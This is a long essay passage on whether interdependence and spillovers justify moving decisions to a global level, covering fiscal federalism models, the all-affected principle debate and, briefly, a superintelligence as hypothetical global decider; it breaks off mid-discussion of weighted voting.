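# Does every choice belong to everyone? Spillovers, interdependence and the limits of global decision

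## The argument and the terms it uses

The interdependence argument is the inference that because a choice affects everyone, everyone should decide it, or someone should decide it on everyone's behalf. It appears in economics, democratic theory and debates about world government, usually as an extension of the spillover test, a more modest rule that assigns each decision to the smallest unit containing all its important effects. A city council can set the hours of a street market because the people who gain or lose by those hours mostly live in the city. A river that runs through several provinces needs an authority that covers all of them. When goods, gases and diseases cross every border, the smallest sufficient unit under this rule seems to be the whole world.

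Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nearly every choice affects people elsewhere.
2. People whom a choice affects have a claim on how others make it.
3. So the choice belongs to a decider that covers everyone.

The argument is sometimes persuasive. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) begins with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms, and people outside the United States have no democratic means of objecting. Few people would call this a purely Texan matter. But the same argument also seems to apply to a wedding, a new shop or a farmer's choice of crop, where its conclusion looks absurd.

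A critic can reject the argument at any step. One way is to deny that nearly every choice affects people elsewhere enough to matter. The economist Helbling (2010) observes in *What Are Externalities?* that indirect effects are sometimes tiny and become a problem only when they are large. A critic who takes this view can still believe that a world body should make the few choices whose effects are worldwide.

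Another critic, the philosopher Robert Nozick, accepts that a decision can have large effects on other people but denies that this gives them a claim to a say in it. In his example, which the political theorist Warren (2017) discusses in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, several people want to marry someone who loves somebody else. The decision may shape their lives, but none of them gets a vote on it. Warren thinks the example loses its force if only interests in self-determination and self-development count, because a vote on another person's marriage would override those interests. This reply is reasonable, but it means that being affected, even badly, is no longer enough to establish a claim.

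One can also accept both premises and reject the inference, because outsiders can have influence without the decision moving to a higher level. Fung and Gray mention a right to speak in a public council and a duty on decision makers to review how their decisions affect others. Moving a decision upwards also has drawbacks. Oates's decentralization theorem addresses these by showing when local provision is at least as good as a uniform central policy.

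Much of the argument's force depends on an ambiguity in the word "affects". If it means leaving any causal trace, the opening premise is close to certain. But people plausibly have a claim to a say only over effects that matter a good deal to somebody. If the word keeps the broad meaning throughout, the claim to a say becomes very hard to believe, and if it keeps the narrower one, most choices do not affect people elsewhere.

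People who use the argument also tend to treat three questions as one: who is affected, which is a question of fact; who should have a say, which is a moral question; and which level should decide, which is a question of institutional design. If a school wants to start an hour later, the change affects pupils most, then parents and teachers, then bus drivers, employers and motorists. Parents and teachers may have a say through their association, which Fung and Gray cite as a familiar case of giving influence to the people with most at stake. Pupils often have no say. The school or its district decides, and nobody treats the effect on motorists as a reason for a national ministry to set the timetable.

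The answers can vary independently. A world ruler could decide everything without consulting anyone, while a village could decide about its own stream after hearing from every farmer downstream. The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. It addresses only the moral question, although the philosopher Robert Goodin extends it to give everyone in the world a vote on any decision that might affect them. Warren treats "Included in what?" as a further question, and notes that for some effects no responsible body yet exists. He counts the Paris Accords as a step towards creating one for climate change. Governments still write their own national plans under those accords.

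### Four kinds of effect

An externality is an effect of a choice on people who did not take part in making it. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* gives the example of students who make noise in the street late at night, disturbing the residents' sleep, and suffer none of the harm themselves. Externalities can also be welcome, as when a neighbour's garden brightens a walk to work. Helbling uses the word only for effects large enough to be a problem. In the broader sense defined here, almost every choice has an externality, so finding one tells us little about who should decide.

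A spillover is an externality that crosses a boundary between jurisdictions. If a town bans lorries from its high street and the drivers use the next town's instead, the people who live there cannot vote for the council that imposed the ban. The students' noise, by contrast, stays inside one town, so the people it wakes can complain to their own council.

A public good has two properties: one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and nobody can keep others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates the second with Bob, who pays for a streetlight and cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. National defence is the standard large example. The philosopher Baltzly (2024), in *Two (Lay) Dogmas on Externalities*, argues that many people, including some economists, wrongly treat public goods and externalities as the same thing, and that this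 makes them slower to look for negotiated, market-based solutions. A dog that digs up the neighbour's flower bed, for example, causes an externality without creating a public good. Calling a good "public" also doesn't settle which level of government should handle it, since a streetlight is a public good for one street.

A price effect is an effect that a choice has on other people only through market prices. When several families move to a village and bid for houses, for example, rents rise for tenants who never meet them. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, and the standard definition of an externality excludes it. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Externalities and Public Goods* suggests that economists exclude it to separate effects that make an economy less efficient from those that shift gains and losses between people, but finds the line between the two unsatisfactory.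 The distinction matters here because price effects are probably the most common way in which an ordinary choice affects strangers on other continents. Anyone who buys bread slightly affects the price of wheat. Without price effects, the claim that nearly every choice affects people elsewhere loses much of its support.

### What touches all

The best-known early wording of the idea comes from Roman private law. Under a law of the emperor Justinian from 531, when a ward had several guardians, all of them had to approve before anyone could end the joint guardianship, on the ground that what touches all in the same way should be approved by all. Liberty Matters' *Magna Carta* (2015) describes how medieval lawyers used this text, which had nothing to do with government, to justify the power of early parliaments to bind the people they represented. The essay defends this use, which a cynic might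 call an artificial stretch, by arguing that jurists of the period routinely looked for the principle beneath a narrow rule, in this case a principle of due process, and applied it to situations that Rome had never faced.

Edward I of England used the maxim in a 1295 letter to the archbishop of Canterbury, which Fordham's *Three Summonses to the Parliament of 1295* reproduces. He complained that the king of France was withholding Gascony and had gathered a fleet to conquer England. He wrote that what affects all, all should approve, and so a common danger should be met "by means provided in common". He told the archbishop to bring his clergy, or proctors with full power to act for them. In a companion letter, he told the sheriff of Northamptonshire to have knights, citizens and burgesses elected with full power to act for their communities, so that a lack of such power would not hold up the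 business.

Approval by all had therefore come to mean approval by representatives, whose agreement bound people who stayed at home. Bracton, the thirteenth-century authority on English law, had already set out an even weaker version, in which a court had to summon and hear everyone concerned but did not need them all to agree.

This history is only a partial precedent for the interdependence argument. The guardians were a closed group whose rights a court could already recognise, and Edward already ruled the kingdom whose consent he wanted. In both cases the maxim governed who had to take part in a decision at an existing level, and nobody used it to show that a higher level ought to exist.

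### Kant and Dewey

Immanuel Kant came closer to a worldwide version but stopped short of it. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that the community of peoples had grown so close that "a violation of rights in one place is felt throughout the world". He went further in a footnote, postulating that all people who can influence one another must stand under some civil constitution. Together, these two claims seem to imply a world state.

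Kant himself drew more limited conclusions. He restricted the law of world citizenship to hospitality, meaning a stranger's right not to be treated with hostility on arriving in another country. The host may turn the stranger away as long as this does not destroy him. Between states, Kant proposed a league that would keep the peace without ruling its members. He conceded that a world republic was correct in theory, but said that states refused it in practice. Scholars still argue about whether he meant the league as a substitute for a federation with coercive powers or as a step towards one.

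In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of the same essay, Kant judged separate states, even under a standing threat of war, preferable to their fusion under a single world monarchy. He thought that laws lose force as a government rules over a larger territory, and that a world monarchy would end in a "soulless despotism" that decays into anarchy.

That is partly a claim about competence, so it might not apply to a sufficiently capable central authority. Kant also argued that states already have lawful constitutions of their own and have therefore outgrown any right of others to force them under a wider one. This reason would hold however capable the central authority was.

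In *The Public and Its Problems*, the American philosopher John Dewey (1927) asks what makes something public. For him, a conversation between two people is private as long as its consequences stay with them, but not if they are merchants planning a monopoly, which would affect others. He defines a public as everyone affected so much by the indirect consequences of other people's dealings that someone has to look after those consequences systematically. He gives the example of blood feuds, in which an injury between two men drew in relatives and friends until whole families suffered for generations. The people caught up in these feuds set up ways to settle such quarrels.

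Dewey thus builds a threshold into the definition. The effects must reach beyond the parties, and they must be serious enough to need control. A friendship also affects other people, but the state takes no interest in it unless it becomes a conspiracy. The definition leaves open who judges that control has become necessary.

Dewey explained borders in the same way. Mountains, seas and unfamiliar languages had once stopped the consequences of people's actions from spreading, and so had marked out separate states. Steam, the telegraph and the world war had removed those barriers, but no political organisation existed on the new scale. He also saw pressure to centralise government in American politics. A voter who favours local government finds that drink brought in from elsewhere defeats the local ban on alcohol, so he comes to support a national one. By the 1920s, Dewey remarked, the South,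 the traditional home of states' rights, had become the chief supporter of national prohibition.

Dewey complained that there were "too many publics", and he did not conclude that all humanity formed a single one. Each serious consequence creates its own group of affected people, and these groups only partly overlap. A body set up for the people who depend on a railway will not match the group who drink from a river. If Dewey is right, interdependence supports having many overlapping bodies at least as well as it supports having a single global one.

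### When the decider is a superintelligence

A superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person or human institution at almost every task, would make all this matter more. Dewey noted that people's power to detect consequences has varied with their tools of knowledge, and that better methods of thinking reveal consequences that coarser ones missed. He described American farmers who expanded and borrowed during the war and were then hurt by a collapse in demand that they could hardly have foreseen. Even specialists, he wrote, traced such chains of cause and effect only after the event.

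That ignorance has limited the use of the interdependence argument, since nobody can demand a say over an effect that nobody has traced. Limited reach has also restricted it, because a ruler who learned of a distant harm still had to work through officials who were slow, few or disobedient. A superintelligence could trace far more effects, some of them in advance, and act on them everywhere at once. Many more choices would then have identifiable consequences for strangers, and a central authority could no longer claim that it lacked the means to deal with them. The effects themselves would be no more important than before, so being able to calculate how one person's breakfast changes the world price of coffee would still be little reason to regulate breakfast.

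Such a system could serve as global decider in two ways. It could carry out humanity's collective choice, made through votes, treaties or some other procedure, or it could act on its own judgement of what is best for everyone. A system that acts on its own judgement can weigh people's interests carefully and still give them no say. So if the argument's second step means that people have a claim to a say, the argument cannot justify a superintelligence that rules by its own judgement. It could do so only if people's claim were merely to have their interests taken into account.

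Kant's distinction between republican and despotic government describes the difference. A republic separates the power that makes the laws from the power that executes them, while in a despotism the ruler administers the public will "as his own will". A superintelligence that both chose the policy and carried it out would be despotic by this definition, even if its aims were benevolent. In a footnote on equality, Kant also imagined a superhuman mind, "the great Aeon", with the most sublime reason he could think of short of God. He saw no reason why duty should fall only to himself and the right to command only to the Aeon, so long as each did his duty at his own post.

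A system that perfectly carried out the wishes of a global majority could still overrule a town on the hours of its street market, so faithful execution would not settle which level should decide. Carrying out decisions and making them also become harder to separate as instructions get vaguer. A system told to keep a particular chemical out of a particular river has little left to decide. If it is told to prevent serious harm across borders, however, it must work out which harms are serious and which borders matter, and so makes most of the decision itself.

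## Weighing spillovers against uniform policy

Economists who study fiscal federalism, the division of taxing, spending and regulation among levels of government, work out which level should decide by comparing the losses from each. A town that decides for itself ignores how its choice affects its neighbours, which leaves them worse off. A national government takes the neighbours into account but tends to set the same policy for every town, which serves people in unusual towns badly. Either loss can be larger, so showing that a choice spills over a boundary does not establish who should decide, because it measures at most one of the two.

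Fiscal federalists can therefore accept the interdependence argument's first premise, that nearly every choice affects people elsewhere, and still reject its conclusion. In practice, governments don't consistently use spillovers to decide which level of government should set policy. Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, points out that in 1970 the US Congress had a federal agency set nationwide limits on air pollution, but two years later it told the states to set their own standards for water. Rivers cross state lines much as the wind does, and Oates saw no clear reason for the difference.

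In *Making Sense of Subsidiarity* (1993), the economists Begg, Cremer and colleagues set a stricter condition for centralising power in the European Community. They argued that centralising is likely to be desirable when governments both do much worse acting separately than they would by cooperating and cannot trust one another to keep an agreement to cooperate. Spillovers do not meet this condition if neighbours can deal with them by agreement or if they are too small to be worth an agreement. The economists saw a better case for Community action on pollution of the Rhine, which several countries share, than on the quality of drinking water, which the Community already regulated.

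### Oates's theorem

The American economist Wallace Oates laid the groundwork for this comparison in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. His decentralization theorem concerns a public good, such as street cleaning, that people consume only in their own locality. It assumes that supplying any given level of the good in any given place costs the same whether the local or the central government does it. Oates showed that if each local government supplies the efficient level for its own residents, the result is always at least as efficient as any uniform level the central government could supply everywhere.

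Suppose a central authority gives every town ten hours of street cleaning a week, and each town could have bought the same ten hours itself at the same cost. A town choosing for itself would change the number only if that left its residents better off after paying for it, so no town does worse by choosing. Since no town's streets matter to anyone outside it, total welfare across all towns cannot be lower either.

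In symbols, let Bᵢ(g) be the benefit to town i's residents of a level g, and Cᵢ(g) its cost. If gᵢ* is the level that makes Bᵢ − Cᵢ as large as possible, then for any uniform level u

Bᵢ(gᵢ*) − Cᵢ(gᵢ*) ≥ Bᵢ(u) − Cᵢ(u).

Adding these inequalities over all the towns gives the theorem. The totals are equal only if u is a best level for every town.

The proof fails if any of its assumptions is false. With spillovers, a town's benefit depends on what other towns choose, so the choices that are best for each town separately may not be best for all of them together. If a single national contractor could clean streets more cheaply, the cost on the right-hand side would be smaller and the inequality might not hold. And a centre that could vary its policy from town to town could copy the local result exactly and so do just as well.

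Oates's theorem also assumes that local governments supply the efficient level of each public service. A town whose mayor owns the street-cleaning firm may buy far too much street cleaning, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer that town's choice to a national rule.

The result follows almost from logic alone, because a government that must treat all towns alike has fewer options than towns choosing separately. It establishes the direction of the difference but not the size, which Oates notes depends on how strongly demand responds to price and how much costs differ between places. For example, if one town draws its water from a clean spring and another has to remove arsenic, the best drinking water standard may differ between them even if their residents want the same things.

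A defender of the interdependence argument can reply that the theorem assumes away spillovers, which are the point in dispute. If every choice spills over a little, the theorem's conditions never hold exactly. It is then useful only as a benchmark, and only if we can work out how far a given spillover moves the answer away from it.

### Matching the boundary to the good

One response is to redraw the boundaries of governments until nothing important spills over. The economist Mancur Olson named this idea the principle of fiscal equivalence in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969). Under this principle, the area that benefits from a public good should coincide with the area whose government provides and pays for it.

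A decision can do harm when the group making it is either smaller or larger than the group it affects. Suppose that a dyke costs 100 and would protect three villages, with a benefit of 40 to each. No single village would build it alone, but the three together would, because they would gain 120. If a province of thirty villages made the decision and split the cost equally, twenty-seven of them would pay about 3.3 each for a dyke that does nothing for them, and they could vote it down. The province contains all the effects of the dyke but may still make the wrong choice, because most of its villages don't benefit.

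The spillover test accounts for both dangers because it selects the smallest unit that contains the important effects. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, recommends nearly the same rule, which is to assign a service to the lowest level of government that encompasses its benefits and costs. He offers this as a guideline with exceptions and notes that a service considered local in one country may be provincial or national in another. The interdependence argument keeps enlarging the unit to include more distant effects, without accounting for the drawback of adding people who have almost nothing at stake.

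Perfect matching is hard to achieve. It would require a separate government for each of Dewey's overlapping publics, and voters would have to monitor all of them. Many effects also fade gradually with distance, so they have no edge where a boundary could be drawn.

Oates's classification of pollutants suggests how common this is. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so the matching unit is the whole world. Oates calls this case not widely applicable, though it also includes damage to the ozone layer. Household refuse and local drinking water are near the opposite extreme, with almost entirely local effects. Most pollution does damage both locally and in neighbouring areas. A local government is then too small to take all the damage into account, while a national one covers many places the pollution never reaches, so the choice is between two imperfect units.

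### A model with two districts

Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, set out what has become the standard small model of this choice. It has two districts with equal populations, and nobody moves between them. Each district has its own public good, say parks, and every unit of park costs p. If district i has gᵢ units and the other district has gⱼ, residents of district i value the parks at

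mᵢ[(1 − k) ln gᵢ + k ln gⱼ].

Here mᵢ measures how much the residents of district i like parks, and k is the weight they put on the other district's parks. This weight ranges from 0, where they care only about their own parks, to 1/2, where they care equally about both. The logarithm means that each doubling of a park system adds the same benefit, so the first few parks matter most.

A district that decides for itself compares what one more unit is worth to its own residents, mᵢ(1 − k)/gᵢ, with the price p. It stops building when the two are equal, which gives

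local choice: gᵢ = mᵢ(1 − k)/p.

It leaves out the benefit to visitors from next door, mⱼk/gᵢ. A planner who counted everybody would include that benefit and go on building a little longer:

ideal level: gᵢ = [mᵢ(1 − k) + mⱼk]/p.

Oates's centre also counts everybody but has to give both districts the same amount. The total benefit is then (m₁ + m₂) ln g and the cost is 2pg, so

uniform central choice: g = (m₁ + m₂)/2p.

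The spillover k has dropped out. If both districts have the same parks, it makes no difference how residents divide their attention between them.

Now suppose m₁ = 8, m₂ = 2 and p = 1, so the first district likes parks four times as much as the second. With no spillover, the districts build 8 and 2 units, which is ideal, while the centre builds 5 in each. With a spillover of k = 0.2, the ideal amounts are 6.8 and 3.2. The districts build 6.4 and 1.6 on their own, which are both too low. The centre still builds 5 in each, which is 1.8 too few in the first district and 1.8 too many in the second.

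The table gives the total surplus, meaning everyone's benefit from the parks minus the cost of the parks. Only differences between the figures matter, since the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

| Spillover k | Local choice | Uniform central choice | Ideal levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.02 | 6.09 | 8.02 |
| 0.1 | 7.14 | 6.09 | 7.30 |
| 0.2 | 6.13 | 6.09 | 6.76 |
| 0.3 | 4.96 | 6.09 | 6.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 6.09 | 6.09 |

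Residents do better in total when each district decides alone, until k, the weight they put on their neighbours' parks, reaches about 0.20. From there on, they do better if the centre decides. Even a weight just below 0.20 is a large spillover by most standards.

Only part of the fall in the local column is waste. The ideal column falls too, because a higher k makes the people who love parks depend more on the district that has few of them. Between k = 0 and k = 0.3, the local surplus drops by 3.06, of which 1.64 would be lost even under a perfect planner. The remaining 1.43, allowing for rounding, is the loss from ignoring the neighbours. The loss from uniformity, which is the gap between the centre's surplus and the ideal, shrinks over the same range from 1.93 to 0.29. The threshold is the value of k at which the two losses are equal.

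### What moves the threshold

The threshold depends on how much the districts' tastes differ. If tastes are identical, uniform policy has no drawback, so the smallest spillover is enough to make central provision better. If they differ, the threshold lies strictly between no spillover and complete spillover, as Simpson (2020) sets out in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*. It is about 0.13 for tastes of 6 and 4, 0.185 for 7 and 3, and 0.20 for 8 and 2.

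With 9 and 1, it falls slightly, to just under 0.20, instead of continuing to rise. Extreme disagreement increases the losses from local choice as well as those from uniform policy. At k = 0.2, the second district would build 0.8 units of park, where the ideal is 2.6, because the people who most want parks there live in the other district and have no say. So a bigger difference in tastes usually strengthens the case for local choice, but it can also make a neglected spillover more harmful.

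Whether local or uniform standards work better depends on more than spillovers. Oates describes simulations by the economists List and Mason of two governments that control a pollutant crossing their border. Separate local standards could beat a uniform central one despite the spillover if the places differed significantly and the initial pollution was not too high. Otherwise the central standard did better. Applying the spillover test to a real pollutant therefore requires knowing how much of it is already in the air or water, as well as who affects whom.

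Besley and Coate assume that residents stay where they are. Bloch and Zenginobuz (2015), however, find in *Oates' Decentralization theorem with Imperfect Household Mobility* that letting households move more easily strengthens the case for central government. Local governments then compete with each other and supply less of the public good, while under central government, people whom the majority treats badly can move to the district it favours.

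The total surplus also doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the example, both districts pay equal shares of the centre's spending. At k = 0.3 the uniform policy raises the total surplus by 1.13, but the first district gains 3.02 while the second loses 1.89 because it helps pay for parks it never wanted. The second district loses from central provision at every value of k. The first district gains even at k = 0.1, where the total falls, because it gets more parks next door and the second district pays half the bill. A district's support for central action is therefore poor evidence that the spillover is large enough to justify it.

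Feidler and Staal (2008), in *Centralized and decentralized provision of public goods*, find a related problem when districts differ in population rather than taste. In their model, each district holds a referendum, and provision is centralised only if both agree. The smaller district always agrees. The larger one has to share the cost of the smaller district's public goods, so it agrees only when spillovers are well above the level at which centralisation would raise total surplus. The result is too little centralisation. Whether centralisation should depend on total surplus or on each district's consent is a moral question that cannot be settled by calculating the surplus.

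The district and the centre can share the decision, though all these comparisons assume that one or the other must make it. In *Fiscal Federalism in the 21st Century*, Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart describe the standard remedy for spillovers, a matching grant. The centre pays part of the cost of each unit of a public good, and the district still chooses how many units to buy. The centre's share rises with the size of the spillover.

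In the two-district example with k = 0.2, a grant that exactly corrected the local choices would cover half of the second district's costs and only about 6 per cent of the first's. To set those rates, the centre would need to know both districts' tastes, and then it might as well choose the parks itself. A uniform 20 per cent grant is cruder but requires only an estimate of the spillover. If each district treats the national tax that pays for the grants as fixed, they build 8 and 2 units, and the total surplus is 6.36, which is higher than under either pure arrangement. The threshold at which uniform central provision does better rises only modestly, from about 0.20 to about 0.23, but the centre does not have to take over the decision.

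In some models, spillovers do no harm that needs correcting. Agrawal and colleagues describe one by Ogawa and Wildasin in which towns compete for investment that causes pollution, some of which drifts across the border. Each town has an incentive to set its taxes too low to attract investment, but also an incentive to set them higher to drive some of the pollution away, and the two distortions cancel out. Agrawal and colleagues regard such results as exceptions to the general rule that spillovers lead to inefficiency, which seems right, since they depend on the two distortions happening to be the same size.

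### When more spillover favours local choice

*Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (Koethenbuerger, 2008) showed that larger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for central decision-making, though most discussions of the subject assume they do. The result holds even under Oates's assumptions that every government is benevolent and that the centre sets a uniform policy.

In Koethenbuerger's model, the people of a region enjoy all of its own spending on the public good plus a fraction α of the neighbouring region's. A higher α therefore makes every unit that anyone has already paid for useful to more people. This does the most good under whichever arrangement spends more. Koethenbuerger found that as α rises, the centre's advantage over local choice changes at the rate

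(central spending − local spending)/(1 + α).

When spillovers are small and demand for the public good is elastic enough, a region that is very keen on the good spends so much that the regions' total exceeds what a centre would spend on two average regions. In that case, a small increase in the spillover increases the advantage of local choice.

Koethenbuerger illustrates the model with regions whose taste parameters are 7 and 2. Suppose that the benefit is the taste parameter times 2√G, where G is the amount of the good a region enjoys, and that each unit costs 1. With no spillover, the regions spend 49 and 4, while the centre spends 20.25 in each. Total net benefit is 12.5 higher under local choice. At α = 0.08, the keener region still spends about 49, and enough of the benefit reaches its neighbour that the neighbour spends almost nothing. The advantage of local choice grows to about 13.2.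 The second region's apparent free-riding is mostly a saving on a good it now gets from its neighbour.

The effect disappears when benefits are logarithmic, so the parks example could not have shown it. It also occurs only where local choice is already better. Koethenbuerger proved that, in this model, an increase in spillovers never shifts the advantage from the centre to local choice. Once spillovers pass the threshold, further increases always widen the centre's advantage.

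## Giving everyone affected a say

Oates and other economists compare levels of government by what they provide, such as parks or clean water. A central government could provide all of this well without letting anyone take part in its decisions. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Anyone who accepts this principle and thinks nearly every choice affects people everywhere seems committed to a worldwide electorate for almost every decision.

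Many scholars trace the modern principle to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion available. Fung and Gray recount that Dahl had doubts about it almost at once. Three people in the same city might have very different stakes in its schools and zoning, so each decision would seem to need its own electorate. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. A Latin American friend told Dahl, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results profoundly affected his country.

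Dahl found these implications troubling. Robert Goodin accepts the last of them and extends it to the whole world.

### How the electorate becomes the world

Goodin's argument in his 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, starts from a problem of timing. Suppose a government must bury some waste near one of two villages, and the waste will affect only the village it chooses. Whichever village it chooses, only the people there should have voted. So the government would need to know the result of the vote before it could decide who may vote.

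The obvious fix is to include everyone who would be affected by any of the options, so both villages vote. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, criticises Goodin's conclusion but agrees that both groups should take part in such a case.

But someone has to choose the options. If the government never considers a third site or producing less waste, the people who would have gained from those options get no vote. Whoever set the agenda would in effect choose the electorate too. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin therefore includes everyone whose interests are probably at stake in "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda".

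Giving everyone affected a say leaves out hardly anyone because, as Lagerspetz explains, a dollar or an hour spent on one thing could have gone to something else. The money for burying the waste could have paid for a clinic in Malawi, so the clinic's would-be patients have an interest in the decision too. Goodin concluded that, ideally, almost every person alive would be able to vote on "virtually everything virtually everywhere".

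There is good reason to count options that are not on the official agenda. Otherwise, a state that dumps waste in a river could deny its neighbours a vote by never proposing to stop. Counting every possible option is harder to defend, because everyone a government could have helped would then count as affected by its decision not to help them. Counting only options with a realistic chance of adoption would include the neighbours downstream without including the whole world. But someone would have to judge which options were realistic, and a government that wanted to keep outsiders from voting would probably say that very few were.

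Goodin also thinks the alternative, taking existing communities as given, is worse. He argues that nobody could then object on democratic grounds to an electorate that leaves out women or Aboriginal Australians. A community in which one person in a thousand can vote would then be as democratic as one in which every adult can.

Goodin would still limit the power of his worldwide electorate. He thinks the reasons for counting votes at all are also reasons against letting a majority vote for torture or genocide. He adds a duty to protect future generations, who have interests at stake but cannot vote.

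### From a world electorate to an upper tier

Goodin never expected governments to adopt this ideal in full. In 2007 he suggested looking for the closest workable approximation. By 2011 he conceded that a world electorate might be politically impossible, and perhaps even morally undesirable while people have so little empathy for strangers.

International law could protect outsiders without giving them a vote, by entitling them to compensation. A state that polluted a shared river would have to pay the people downstream, but they would have no say in whether it polluted. Compensation also covers far fewer people than Goodin's original argument does, because a court can award it to people harmed by an actual decision, but hardly to everyone who would have gained from an option that nobody considered.

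Goodin's more recent proposal keeps the vote but narrows what people vote on. It appears in his chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), the first part of their open-access volume *Empowering Affected Interests*. He argues that territory used to be a reasonable basis for an electorate because people who lived near one another dealt with one another more often, more deeply, more predictably and in more ways. Now that governments and firms can easily affect people far away, territory is a worse basis. He would add a higher tier of government in which everyone affected by a foreign state or subject to its laws would have a vote. This tier would handle only matters that cross borders or that lower tiers cannot or will not handle well. Local people would still vote alone on purely local matters.

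Everyone would have one equal vote for representatives in the upper tier. Goodin defends this by arguing that people have more at stake in some issues than in others, but that these differences roughly balance out over a wide enough range of issues. This defence does not apply to a body with a single task, such as a water board. The upper tier therefore needs to handle a broad range of issues to justify equal votes, which is awkward for a government with limited powers.

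### Three objections

Lagerspetz argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one but makes the principle useless for its original purpose. The principle attracted people because it seemed to offer a way to decide who belongs in an electorate. A vote cannot settle that question, because someone would first have to decide who could take part in the vote. On Goodin's reading, the ideal electorate has no boundaries, so the boundaries that any workable electorate needs must come from something other than the principle.

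Goodin's upper tier supports this point. It leaves local matters to local people because of a separate principle of decentralisation. He says the all-affected principle determines only who should vote on whatever we settle by voting. His position is consistent, but it does little to support the interdependence argument's conclusion that a choice belongs at a higher level. If Goodin is right, that conclusion needs a separate argument.

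Lagerspetz also objects to approximating a world electorate with the next largest one. Suppose a village must decide where to dig a well, and a worldwide vote is impractical because almost none of the voters would know anything about the village. A national vote has the same problem, because most of the nation knows nothing about the village either. The best workable electorate may be the village.

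A utilitarian who cannot achieve the best outcome can still rank the others by total utility. Lagerspetz thinks that supporters of the all-affected principle have no such single measure, because the principle can be only one of several requirements for a good decision. One arrangement may include more of the people affected while another gives them more control, and the principle gives no way to tell which is closer to the ideal.

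His remaining objection concerns people who have a vote but nothing at stake. Suppose a decision affects 1,000 people, and 1,000,000 unaffected people can also vote on it. The million can then outvote the 1,000, even though the principle's appeal comes from the value of self-government.

### A million voters with nothing at stake

Goodin replies that including too many people does no harm. If people vote only according to their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random. About half of the million will vote each way, their votes will cancel out, and the 1,000 will decide the matter.

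Random votes cancel out only approximately, however. If a million people each toss a coin, one side typically ends up ahead by several hundred votes or more. The standard deviation of the lead is the square root of the number of voters, which here is 1,000, as large as the whole affected group. Even if all 1,000 affected people vote yes, they win only about 84 per cent of the time. If they split 600 to 400, the larger side wins only about 58 per cent of the time.

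Now suppose a few of the unaffected people always vote no, the rest of them still vote at random, and all the affected people vote yes.

| Unaffected people who always vote no | Share of the million | Chance that the affected people win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 84% |
| 500 | 0.05% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 16% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 2% |

A lean of three in a thousand is enough to defeat a unanimous group almost every time. Opinion polls could not reliably detect a lean that small.

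Frazer's *Including the Unaffected* describes a variant by Frederick Whelan, who expects unaffected people to stay at home. This removes the random noise, so the 1,000 are certain to win if nobody else votes. But they still lose if 1,001 of the million vote against them.

People with nothing at stake often do have opinions. Lagerspetz mentions prejudice, mistaken beliefs about their own interests, and nosy preferences about how others live. He adds that if Goodin were right, every demand for autonomy would be pointless, and a large country could annex a small one without harming it as long as the small country's people kept equal votes. Goodin concedes in a footnote that it is a concern if the unaffected don't vote at random, and gives the example of expatriates who still vote in a country they have left.

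Frazer values the opinions of people with nothing at stake because such people can be impartial. Courts choose judges and jurors with no interest in the case for the same reason. He imagines two countries whose electorates agree to make each other's policies, though he admits this would probably be a poor use of impartiality. He defends such arrangements only where the people affected consent, so his argument would not justify adding the million to the electoral roll against the wishes of the 1,000.

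### The suitors and the orchestra

Nozick's example of the suitors, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), raises a different kind of objection to the principle. Four men propose to the same woman, and her answer matters greatly to all of them. But she has the right to decide, so the men lose nothing they were entitled to when she decides alone.

His other examples concern livelihoods. The musicians of the Symphony of the Air depended on their conductor, Arturo Toscanini, and most would probably have had to take much worse jobs if he retired. They still had no right to a say in whether he retired. Similarly, if someone lends a bus to a group for a year and they organise their lives around it, their dependence does not entitle them to vote on whether the owner gets it back.

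These cases show that a person can have a great deal at stake in a decision without having a right to vote on it. The number of people affected does not change this, since the suitors outnumber the woman four to one. Nozick allows that people may still have a weaker duty to consider others when they make decisions that are theirs to make.

He also draws a much broader conclusion. Once we set aside the decisions that other people have a right to make, and the acts that violate someone's rights, he doubts that any important decisions remain over which being affected could give anyone a say. This is less convincing. The examples work because almost everyone already agrees who has the right to choose a spouse or to retire. But people disagree about how much carbon dioxide a country has the right to emit, or how much water it has the right to take from a shared river, and an argument that starts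 from settled rights cannot resolve that disagreement.

In *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, Miklosi (2012) finds a related gap in arguments for global democracy that start from economic interdependence, which is that they don't make clear enough what is wrong with being affected. If one factory loses customers to a better factory abroad and another loses its water to a dam upstream, both are affected, but only the second has an obvious complaint.

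### Weighting votes by stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose repairing the principle by giving people more voting power when they have more at stake. Under their rule, people with no stake have no vote, so the million could not outvote the 1,000. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think this explains why local people should decide local matters. They argue that giving everyone an equal vote on everything would show people equal respect, but very little of it. They also think their rule calls for some kind of world government, because many issues now have worldwide consequences.

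They support the rule with a theorem. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests, and let f be a function that gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. In a choice between x and y, person i's vote has the weight

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|.

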